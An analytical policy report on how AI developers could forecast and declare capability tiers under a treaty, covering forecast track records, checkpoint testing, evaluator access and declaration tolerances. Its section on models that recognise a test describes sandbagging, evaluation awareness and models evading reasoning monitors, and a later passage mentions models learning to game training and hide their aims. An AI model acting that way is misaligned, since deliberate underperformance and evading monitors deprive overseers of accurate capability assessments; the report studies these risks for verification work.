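Both results in the right-hand column include Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. It scored 80.9% in Anthropic's own tests and about 74% with a simple public agent program that gives the model only a command line. Pimpale's team used a different program, so the low-elicitation comparison is rough.

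The high forecast was therefore slightly too high, and the low one was about 20 points too low. The team expected low-elicitation scores to reach 90% in January 2028. On an S-shaped curve through its two forecasts, scores would have reached 74% around November 2026, a year later than they did.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious. Nearly all the models in their data had improved mainly through pretraining, but OpenAI had just introduced a new approach with o1, which reasons at length before it answers. By the end of 2025 most leading models reasoned this way, which probably explains why they needed less help from specialised software. The gap between the simple program and the best one had shrunk from 29 points to about 7. A developer that tested its older models with a simple program and extended the trend would have under-declared its new model's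 capability.

The team also gave wide ranges for when models would reach a given level. Its best guess for when models would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, was around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Mathematics and programming

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, scored 18 months of forecasts by experts, company leaders, the public and himself. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) made the largest errors. AI experts came closer but still predicted slower progress than occurred.

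| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
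| A famous unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The task lengths come from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and are the time each task takes a skilled person. Todd did better on this measure, forecasting 6 hours by the end of 2026, which still looked right in October.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most but still far too low, partly because Todd had not fully appreciated that, on a curve of this kind, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction, measure the size of such steps. Todd's forecast implied a log-odds gain of about 1.1 a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. The actual gain in the first nine months of 2026 was about 3.2, roughly four times that pace.

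Todd gives a second reason. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasts were too high. Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The results are much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make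 radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

Five predictions are a tiny sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones, which are likely to be extreme. But three of the four failures were about how people would use AI at work, whereas Todd's largest errors were about test scores. Models have improved faster on tests than forecasters expected, but have affected jobs more slowly than company leaders expected. Todd also found no large effect on employment so far.

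A forecast can also be too high on one measure and too low on another, as with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed-up of research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario.

For a treaty, the errors on test scores matter most, because a developer that underestimates its model's scores in the same way will under-declare. Adding a fixed amount to every forecast would not reliably correct for this. Most of these forecasts missed the same event, the acceleration after 2024, so their errors are closer to one large mistake than to many independent ones. A correction based on them would have been too large for forecasters like Todd, who had already adjusted to the faster trend, and would be too small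 if progress sped up again.

### One run or the whole field

Todd and Pimpale's team forecast what the whole field would achieve by a given date, without knowing which models companies would train or what data and methods they would use. A developer filing an advance declaration knows all of this about its own run, and can train small models to test the new method. It also forecasts less far ahead. The example developer's pretraining takes 87 days, whereas Todd forecast 16 months ahead. The poor record of public forecasts is therefore weak evidence that developers' forecasts will be poor too.

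In one respect, though, the developer has the harder task. A forecast for the field comes true if any company succeeds. Suppose five companies each train a model that has a 30% chance of reaching tier 3, and that the chances are independent. The probability that at least one model gets there is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

An outside forecaster could say with some confidence that a tier 3 model will exist by the end of the year. Each of the five developers, asked for the most likely tier of its own model, would correctly answer tier 2. If they all declared tier 2, there would be an 83% chance that at least one had under-declared.

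### What developers have published

No leading developer appears to have published a tier that it predicted before a training run and later compared with the result. System cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, give the tier the company assigned after testing. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists one group of evaluations for "High" ability in biology and another for "Critical", the level above. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast, but of how often the finished model would misbehave in use, which OpenAI estimated by simulating its staff's coding work.

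The best public example of a developer forecasting a capability is from 2023. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss and also how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, the test of writing short programs. For the HumanEval forecasts, it excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI reported that the forecasts were accurate for most groups, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. It made these forecasts before training finished and published them afterwards. They covered simple tasks that smaller models could already sometimes do, so they don't show that OpenAI could have predicted a dangerous new ability.

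OpenAI also made something close to a tier forecast in June 2025, when it wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology. A month later it released ChatGPT agent and applied the protections for that level. OpenAI described this as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, so it is uncertain whether ChatGPT agent fulfilled the forecast. The forecast was useful because it gave the company and governments time to prepare, but it covered upcoming models in general and did not name a training run.

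### When the finished model's tier is unclear

Anthropic had faced the same difficulty in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Under its policy, a model needed a set of protections called ASL-3 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a trial where people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%.

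Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It had ruled out a crossing for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. It could rule out the next level up for Opus 4, and ASL-3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. If Anthropic had declared before training that Opus 4 would stay below the threshold, testing the finished model would not have settled whether the declaration was right.

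A dispute in 2026 was about the numerical threshold that Anthropic's policy sets for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when its models' capabilities improve, or are about to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

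Anthropic's public risk report in August said there was a speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In a private version, the company's central estimate was just under 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

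METR also investigated the speed-up, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main calculation used an index that combines many test results, and it gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Converting test scores into a rate of progress requires an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about equally well.

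| Who | Conclusion about the factor of 2 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report, August | Not yet reached |
| Anthropic, private report, August | Probably not reached, but plausible |
| METR, on the July models | Plausibly reached |
| Anthropic, stock market filing, early November | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| Cotra, from METR's November findings | Already reached |

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. These people had overlapping evidence, and none of them was forecasting more than a few months ahead. They disagreed because the true value was close to the threshold and the measurement was too imprecise to show which side it was on. The threshold also depends on how a company's researchers use a model, so testing the model alone could not settle the matter. Outsiders can do little to resolve it either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D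 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

### Models that recognise a test

A tier assigned after training could also be too low because the model recognised a test and deliberately scored low, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model can break into 55 of the 100 test systems, which would put it in tier 3. If it recognises a fifth of the systems as tests and deliberately fails those, it will break into about 44 and land in tier 2. Testing it on more systems of the same kind would not help, because it would recognise a fifth of those too.

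The concern that models hold back on capability tests is becoming harder to dismiss. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which are one way to catch a model holding back. OpenAI assigned Astra its Critical level for cybersecurity and its High level for biology. Mowshowitz noted that scores on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly, and mentioned sandbagging as a possible worry. A small fall could easily have other causes, and a model that recognizes a test may still perform at its full ability.

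Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar limits to its own conclusions: evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, models may have stronger hidden abilities, and abilities may change suddenly with scale. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that much of Anthropic's argument depends on models being unable to hide misbehaviour. If models can't hide it, then observing no misbehaviour is good evidence that there is none.

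Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, without the wider access METR had for its November study. If a model is judged safe because it lacks certain abilities, that judgment is only as reliable as the tests of those abilities.

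### How exact a forecast can be

Even with an honest model and careful testers, a test score varies by chance. Suppose a developer knows that its model has exactly a 45% chance of breaking into each of the 100 systems, independently of the others. It declares tier 2 because tier 3 begins at a score of 50. The model will still score 50 or more about 18% of the time. With 1,000 systems and a boundary of 500, the chance falls below one in 1,000.

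Better forecasting cannot remove this kind of error. If forecasts miss the true success rate by a standard deviation of 3 points and the test adds 5 points of its own, the difference between forecast and score has a standard deviation of

√(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8

Halving the forecasting error only reduces this to 5.2. A forecast can be closer to the truth than the score is, but nobody could show this from a single test.

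Larger tests reduce random error but not the effect of differences in how models are tested. Changing only the agent program shifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's SWE-bench score by more than the error in either of Pimpale's forecasts.

Tests also become too easy. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that it scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A developer could now forecast with great confidence that its next model will score close to 100% on ExploitBench. The forecast would probably be right, but it would not distinguish a model slightly better than GPT-6 Astra from one far more dangerous.

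## How can tests during training correct a declaration?

A developer that declared tier 2 can discover partway through training that its model is heading for tier 3, provided that it tests checkpoints often enough and prepares them properly. A reassessment has five steps:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint and continues the main run.
2. It turns a copy of the checkpoint into a usable model by lowering the learning rate and adding some post-training.
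3. Testers elicit the copy's best performance.
4. They compare the result with what the forecast implied for that point in the run, which will be lower than the forecast for the finished model.
5. The developer confirms the declared tier or declares a new one.

### Why a raw checkpoint looks too weak

For most of pretraining the learning rate is high, so each update changes the weights a lot. This speeds up learning, but the weights keep overshooting, which keeps the loss higher than it needs to be. Near the end, the developer gradually lowers the rate, and the weights settle and the loss falls. This stage, called the cooldown, commonly takes 20% of the run, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025). A checkpoint from before the cooldown lacks this drop in loss. It also hasn't had post-training, so it may score close to zero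 on agent tests even if it could become very capable.

During the first part of its 8-billion-parameter run, Marin used regular cooldowns, lowering the learning rate for 1,000 of every 10,000 steps to see how good the model was, then raising it again. After 200,000 steps, the team switched to 2,000 of every 20,000. This kept the share of training the same but gave the model longer to settle, and its loss fell further on text that resembled its training data. The loss rose on some other texts because they ended with a space and the training data did not. A formatting detail can therefore make the result misleading even for a well-prepared checkpoint.

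Marin's regular cooldowns were part of the main run. A developer can also cool down a copy on a side branch, test it and throw it away while the main run continues at the high learning rate. Marin used such branches to compare training data and to find out why the model was hard to fine-tune. The model's first long cooldown had stopped at a tenth of the peak learning rate. When the team lowered a copy's learning rate by another factor of ten, over about 100 billion tokens, fine-tuning worked better, even though the training loss rose slowly. Testers who stop a cooldown early may therefore underestimate what post-training can add.

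The choice of cooldown data also matters. Marin cooled down its 32-billion-parameter model twice from the same checkpoint, for 32,000 steps each time. The second attempt used different maths data, a better shuffling method and, partway through, extra Python code.

| Test | First cooldown | Second cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 72.9% | 74.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 54.7% | 69.1% |
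| HumanEval (short programs) | 29.3% | 42.7% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 10.4% | 15.3% |

The first cooldown had accidentally included GSM8K's test questions. This seems to have lowered the score, because the model learned the questions in a different format from the one the standard test uses.

A 13-point difference on HumanEval from a single checkpoint is large enough to change a model's tier. Testers should use the data the developer plans to use in the real cooldown, and the declaration should describe that data. Otherwise a developer could get a low score on a hacking test by leaving code out of the test branch's data.

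### What a partial run predicts

A developer can estimate the final loss without a cooldown branch if it has trained a small model in the same way. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, a study from the chip company Cerebras, divided the loss at each point in a run by the final loss:

ℓ(t) = L(t)/L(T)

Here t is the current training step and T is the last one. When the team plotted ℓ against the share of training completed, models of different sizes followed almost the same curve, which researchers call collapse. This happened only if the models had the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter and the same value of

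τ = B/(η × λ × D)

B is the number of tokens in each update, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of training tokens. τ is roughly the share of the run over which the training program averages its updates.

Suppose a small model's loss 30% of the way through training is 1.08 times its final loss. If a large model trained in the same way has a loss of 2.16 at that point, its final loss should be about 2.00. The small model's curve already includes the improvement from lowering the learning rate, so the prediction accounts for it. The team matched a stretch of the curve instead of a single point. It used the method to choose the weight decay for models with 1.7 billion parameters after 30% of training, and for models with 3.3 billion parameters after 10%. In both cases, the predicted losses identified settings almost as good as the best.

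Comparing a run with the shared curve can also reveal problems in training. In one run with 1.8 billion parameters, the loss visibly rose only after 90% of training. Comparison with a smaller model's curve showed that the trouble had begun at about 60%, when the team restarted the job on different hardware and triggered a numerical error in the program. A verifying party with a reference curve could look for undeclared changes in the same way, since a different schedule or ratio of tokens to parameters would also change the curve's shape. It should measure loss on held-out text, because in some of Bergsma's larger models the loss on training text fell faster than expected late in the run while the loss on held-out text followed the expected curve.

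*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits a curve to the first part of a run and extends the curve to the end, without needing a small model.

The forecaster by Hu and colleagues described earlier, called NeuNeu, predicts task scores from the scores of earlier checkpoints, the compute between them, and the probabilities that the current checkpoint gives to a large sample of text. The team trained it on 144 runs of models with up to 1 billion parameters. It then made useful forecasts for other families of models with up to 12 billion parameters. On those families, the error of the usual S-shaped law was about four times as large as on familiar models.

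About 90% of NeuNeu's advantage over the S-shaped law came from using the history of scores with a more flexible model, and only 10% came from the probabilities. A party verifying a treaty declaration could therefore get most of the improvement in its forecasts from test scores and compute figures alone.

For a treaty, the upper end of NeuNeu's ranges matters most. About 22% of scores fell outside the ranges, so about 11% fell above them if the misses were evenly split. Suppose a model enters tier 3 by passing any one of five tests, and the developer has declared that all five scores will stay within their ranges. If the errors were independent, at least one score would end above its range about 45% of the time. Errors on related tests tend to occur together, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a developer should still allow for the number of tests.

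The error also varied by task. It was about 0.5 points on HellaSwag but 5.3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. All 66 tasks involved choosing an answer, so the results don't show that NeuNeu could forecast whether an agent will complete a cyberattack.

### How often to test

The time between tests should depend on how quickly a dangerous ability can grow. Suppose a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve and climbs from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in compute. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), then rise from 1/9 to 9, which is a factor of 81. If compute grows by a factor of k, the odds grow by

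81^(log₁₀ k)

Doubling the compute multiplies the odds by about 3.75, which takes a model from 50% to 79%. Quadrupling it multiplies the odds by about 14, which takes a model from 50% to 93%.

If the developer tests at every doubling and the run ends at a doubling, the last interval without a test is half the run, or 43 days for the example developer. With a test at every fourfold increase, it is three quarters of the run, or 65 days. Watching the loss would give little warning, because the second half of the run would lower it only from about 1.895 to 1.887, according to the corrected formula for pretraining loss and ignoring the effect of the learning rate.

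The table compares four intervals for the example developer. It counts tests from 10% of the run onwards, including one at the end, and assumes that each cooldown branch is a tenth as long as the training before it.

| Growth in compute between tests | Number of tests | Last interval | A 50% success rate rises to | Score at the previous test that leads to 50% | Extra compute for branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
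| 4 times | 2 | 65 days | 93% | 7% | 2.5% |
| 2 times | 4 | 43 days | 79% | 21% | 9% |
| 1.5 times | 6 | 29 days | 68% | 32% | 17% |
| 1.25 times | 11 | 17 days | 60% | 40% | 36% |

The fifth column can help a developer decide where to set an alarm. If tier 3 begins at 50 break-ins out of 100, a developer that tests at every doubling should worry if the model breaks into at least 21 systems halfway through training. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase should worry if it breaks into at least 7 a quarter of the way through.

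The earlier alarm is much less reliable. A model on course for a harmless 35 break-ins would score about 4 at the quarter mark, and the difference between 4 and 7 could easily be chance. By the halfway mark it would score about 13, which is easier to distinguish from 21. Lowering the alarm therefore does not fully make up for testing less often, although a larger set of test systems would help.

These figures depend on the assumed curve. If success instead climbed from 10% to 90% over a single doubling, a model that scored 10% halfway through would finish at 90%. Some abilities appear this abruptly, so testers should also record measures that rise more gradually, such as how many steps of an attack the model completes.

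If tests were instead held every two weeks, compute would double between days 14 and 28 but grow by only 20% between days 70 and 84. This schedule tests the model often late in the run, when it is most capable, but a full cooldown branch for every test would add about a third to the run's compute. The developer could avoid most of that extra compute by running quick tests on raw checkpoints every two weeks and cooling down a copy only when compute doubles or a result is worrying.

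### When the run itself changes

A forecast can also become outdated because the developer changes its plan. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, which the team altered partway through to stop jumps in the loss, is a well-documented case. The team first tried to keep the original design by limiting the size of updates, skipping suspicious ones, rebuilding the records the training program uses to calculate updates, and trying a different optimizer (the method for turning errors into updates). These measures softened or postponed the jumps but did not stop them.

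At step 80,000 the team switched to the design of Qwen3, a Chinese model that rescales some of the numbers used in attention, and kept the weights it had already trained. The loss rose immediately, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and did not jump again. The finished model was trained on 6.4 trillion tokens, 2.7 trillion (42%) of them before the switch.

A declaration that gave only the number of parameters, tokens and FLOP might have remained correct. But any small models the developer had trained for its forecast would have had the old design, so their results might no longer apply. After a change like this, the developer should repeat some of the small runs and test a cooled-down checkpoint of the large model.

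Changes to the data are common too. Marin's 8-billion-parameter run went through five unplanned phases. Its team changed the training text when the original text began to run out, and raised the learning rate again after the first long cooldown because it had more time than expected. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) changed their data more deliberately. They trained their Japanese models on 6.3 trillion tokens, then on another 4.2 trillion from an updated collection with more maths and computer code. New datasets and better ways of selecting text appear during a long run, so a developer that kept strictly to its declared data would often get a worse model.

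Testers therefore need to know about changes as they happen. In *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals, proposed that developers keep a log. Each time the developer went back to an earlier checkpoint, added a dataset or fixed a training task, it would record what it had seen and what it did in response. Outside reviewers could read a redacted version. The log is meant to help detect models that conceal their aims, but a verifying party could also use it to tell when a declaration needed review.

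### Tests during reinforcement learning

Checkpoints from reinforcement learning are easier to test, because by then the model can usually follow instructions and use tools. Deciding when to test them is difficult. The example developer plans to use at most 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after pretraining, which is 5% of its pretraining compute, so a rule that requires a test each time total compute doubles would require none during this stage. Yet DeepSeek achieved R1-Zero's large gain in maths with a smaller share of pretraining compute than that.

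The developer should therefore start a new count when reinforcement learning begins. The model in the earlier example starts at 20%, approaches a ceiling of 60%, and gets halfway there after 10,000 GPU-hours. If it were tested at 5,000 GPU-hours and at each of the next three doublings, it would score 33%, 40%, 47% and 52%. It would cross a tier boundary at 50% between the last two tests, and no doubling would add more than about 7 points. New training tasks could make the scores rise faster, so the developer should also test when it adds tasks such as hacking exercises, regardless of compute.

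Tests at this stage may also catch a model before it learns to hide its abilities or aims. The Apollo researcher expects that a model learning to game its training would at first reason about this openly but might no longer do so by the final checkpoint. The researcher is unsure but thinks this is likely enough to prepare for.

Testers can also compare a suspicious score with scores from earlier checkpoints. If a model's hacking score fell from one checkpoint to the next while its other programming scores rose, the model might be failing on purpose. Training it to refuse harmful requests could produce the same pattern, so testers would need to test a version without that training.

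### Cost and delay

A cooldown branch halfway through the example run would use roughly 2 million chip-hours, which is all 20,000 chips for about four days or a smaller group for longer. The tests themselves cost far less. Ten attempts at the British cyberattack exercise would cost $30,000 to $50,000 at the price per attempt given earlier for a leading model.

Waiting for the results may be a bigger problem. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that companies give outside evaluators anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults and repeat doubtful results. But longer evaluations also take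 up company staff's time and can interfere with release dates.

The model keeps improving while evaluators test an earlier copy of it. Suppose the example developer copies a checkpoint on day 43, cools the copy down on other chips in four days, and gives it to evaluators for four weeks. They report on day 75 that it broke into 21 of the 100 systems. By then the main run has used about 1.7 times as much compute as it had on day 43. On the curve assumed above, the current model would break into about 43 of the systems if it were cooled down too. If the evaluators needed only one week, the model at the time of their report would break into about 29.

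Evaluators can shorten the delay by preparing and automating their tests before the run starts. The Apollo researcher argues that tests during training need not delay a release, because they happen alongside the run. That is true only if nobody has to wait for the results. If a treaty required the developer to pause training until a four-week evaluation was complete, each such evaluation would lengthen the 87-day run by about a third.

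### Who does the tests

A developer can test its own checkpoints fastest, but other governments would have to trust its results. The Apollo researcher describes two ways to involve outsiders. The evaluator can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run and receive the model's answers and reasoning. Or the developer can give the evaluator remote access to the checkpoint to investigate unexpected results. Remote access produces better evidence. Rival governments might find a fixed set of tests easier to accept, because the foreign evaluator would never handle the model. But the developer would have to prove that it had tested the right checkpoint.

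The quality of the result also depends on what evaluators are allowed to do with the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where evaluators send requests and read the answers, from white-box access, where they can also examine the model's internal workings and fine-tune it. The difference matters especially for a checkpoint from pretraining, because evaluators with black-box access would depend on the developer to do the post-training well. White-box access would let them do it themselves, but they would also learn more that a competitor or an attacker could use.

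Since GPT-4, outsiders have tested early checkpoints of OpenAI's models before release, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release come too late for problems that arise earlier in development or during a company's internal use of a model. It calls for evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

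Anthropic and OpenAI began such arrangements in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which publishes its own risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the groups published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

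| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Employee-like access; Anthropic can redact confidential information |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Can sample relevant checkpoints and read training records |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with access to selected checkpoints |
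| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements give outsiders access to checkpoints during development, as a treaty would need. But they focus on how models behave and how well the company monitors them, and do not include checking a model's capability level against a forecast. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, and Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

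Some of the terms between OpenAI and Transluce would not work under a treaty. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Every checkpoint from an unfinished run is internal, so evaluators bound by the same rule could not tell another government that a model was about to exceed its declared tier.

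Other terms can protect secrets while still letting evaluators report a problem. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even if OpenAI removes parts of the public version. At Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Evaluators under a treaty could give their full results to a small international body and tell the other governments only whether the checkpoint was on course for its declared tier.

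## How should a treaty allow for wrong forecasts, and detect dishonest ones?

A treaty can allow for wrong forecasts by setting a tolerance, the largest chance it accepts that a model will exceed its declared tier. If the forecast chance is larger, the developer must declare a higher tier. Dishonesty is hard to detect because honest developers will also be wrong sometimes, so one bad forecast rarely proves it.

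### How much margin a forecast needs

Suppose tier 3 begins at a score of 50% on a hazard test, and a developer forecasts 40% for its next model. Whether it should declare tier 2 depends on how far its forecasts usually miss. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a median error of 4.3 points for forecasts that used hints and 21 points for forecasts from ordinary curves.

If the errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, the median error m is 0.674 standard deviations, so

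σ = m/0.674

chance of reaching tier 3 = 1 − Φ((50 − 40)/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. With a median error of 4.3 points, σ is 6.4 points and the model has about a 6% chance of reaching tier 3. With a median error of 21 points, σ is 31 points and the chance is about 37%.

The table shows which tier the developer must declare under three tolerances, and the highest forecast at which the developer could still declare tier 2.

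| Tolerance | Tier to declare, median error 4.3 | Highest forecast for tier 2 | Tier to declare, median error 21 | Highest forecast for tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Tier 3 | 39.5% | Tier 3 | None |
| 10% | Tier 2 | 41.8% | Tier 3 | 10.1% |
| 40% | Tier 2 | 48.4% | Tier 2 | 42.1% |

With the larger error and a 5% tolerance, the developer could never declare tier 2, because even a forecast of zero leaves a 5.4% chance of reaching 50%. A strict tolerance is practical only if developers can forecast accurately.

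Negotiators could choose the tolerance by comparing the harm of under-declaring with the harm of over-declaring. If under-declaring does R times as much harm, the developer should declare the higher tier whenever the model's chance of reaching it exceeds 1/(1 + R). A tolerance of 5% implies that under-declaring is 19 times as harmful, 10% implies 9 times, and 40% only 1.5 times. A tolerance of 40% would be hard to defend for a tier that includes models able to carry out a serious attack largely on their own.

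These error figures come from tests of mathematics and general knowledge, not hazard tests. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try hints on safety evaluations, so a developer's error on a real hazard test could be much larger.

It is also doubtful that the errors follow a bell curve. One of the team's ordinary curves missed by 88.2 points. If errors followed a bell curve with a median size of 21 points, a miss that large would occur about once in 200 forecasts, but the team made only nineteen such comparisons.

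Forecasts may be biased too. When the team extrapolated the Delphi models' scores to more than ten times the compute, the forecasts were too low if they hid words in the solution and too high if they revealed only its beginning. Averaging the two forecasts cancelled much of the error. If a developer's models score on average 5 points higher than forecast, the 6% chance in the example rises to 22%.

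In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer limits on compute to limits on capability. They would use capability tests only to adjust the compute limits, with "a substantial safety margin" because the tests are imprecise. In the example, the margin under a 10% tolerance is about 8 points if the median error is 4.3 points, and about 40 if it is 21.

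### What a checkpoint changes

Suppose the developer tests a cooled-down checkpoint halfway through training, and this reduces the median error of its forecast to 2 points. The test will usually change the forecast as well:

| New forecast | Chance of reaching tier 3 | Tier under 5% tolerance | Tier under 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04% | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| 44% | 2% | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
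| 46% | 9% | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| 48% | 25% | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

If the forecast is still 40% at the checkpoint, a developer that had to declare tier 3 at the start can lower its declaration to tier 2, whichever median error it started with. If the forecast has risen to 48%, the developer must declare tier 3 under either tolerance, although the model will probably still finish below the boundary.

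### Three ways to declare

The simplest rule is to declare the most likely tier. In the example, that is tier 2 whether the median error is 4.3 points or 21, so the rule ignores the difference between a 6% and a 37% risk of under-declaration.

A treaty could instead require developers to declare the highest plausible tier, for example the tier of a score that the model has a 5% chance of exceeding. That score is 50.5% with the smaller error and 91% with the larger one, so the developer declares tier 3 in both cases. Developers would rarely under-declare under this rule. But if thirty developers each forecast 40% with the smaller error, all thirty will declare tier 3 and about two of their models will reach it. Inspectors would spend most of their time on the other 28, and governments could no longer use tier 3 declarations to identify which runs to worry about.

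Over-declaring has even worse consequences if tier 3 requires other countries' consent. Another draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site for every run above 10²² FLOP. Either country's inspectors could refuse. If tier 3 came with the same rule, a developer that over-declared would give a rival government a veto over a harmless model.

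The third option is a provisional declaration, which the developer revises after testing a checkpoint. Suppose 1,000 developers forecast 40% with a median error of 4.3 points, and the tolerance is 10%. They all declare tier 2, but about 58 of their models are on course for tier 3. If a test at the halfway point reduces the median error to 2 points, about 136 developers will have to raise their declarations, including the developers of all but about 7 of those 58 models. Roughly 85 of the revisions will be unnecessary, compared with about 940 unnecessary tier 3 declarations under the upper-bound rule.

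The weakness of a provisional declaration is that some precautions take too long to add halfway through a run. Belfield notes that the highest of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, is technically and organisationally difficult to reach. This can require restricting access to hardware and software and vetting more staff. A developer that discovers on day 43 that it needs this level won't have it in place by day 87.

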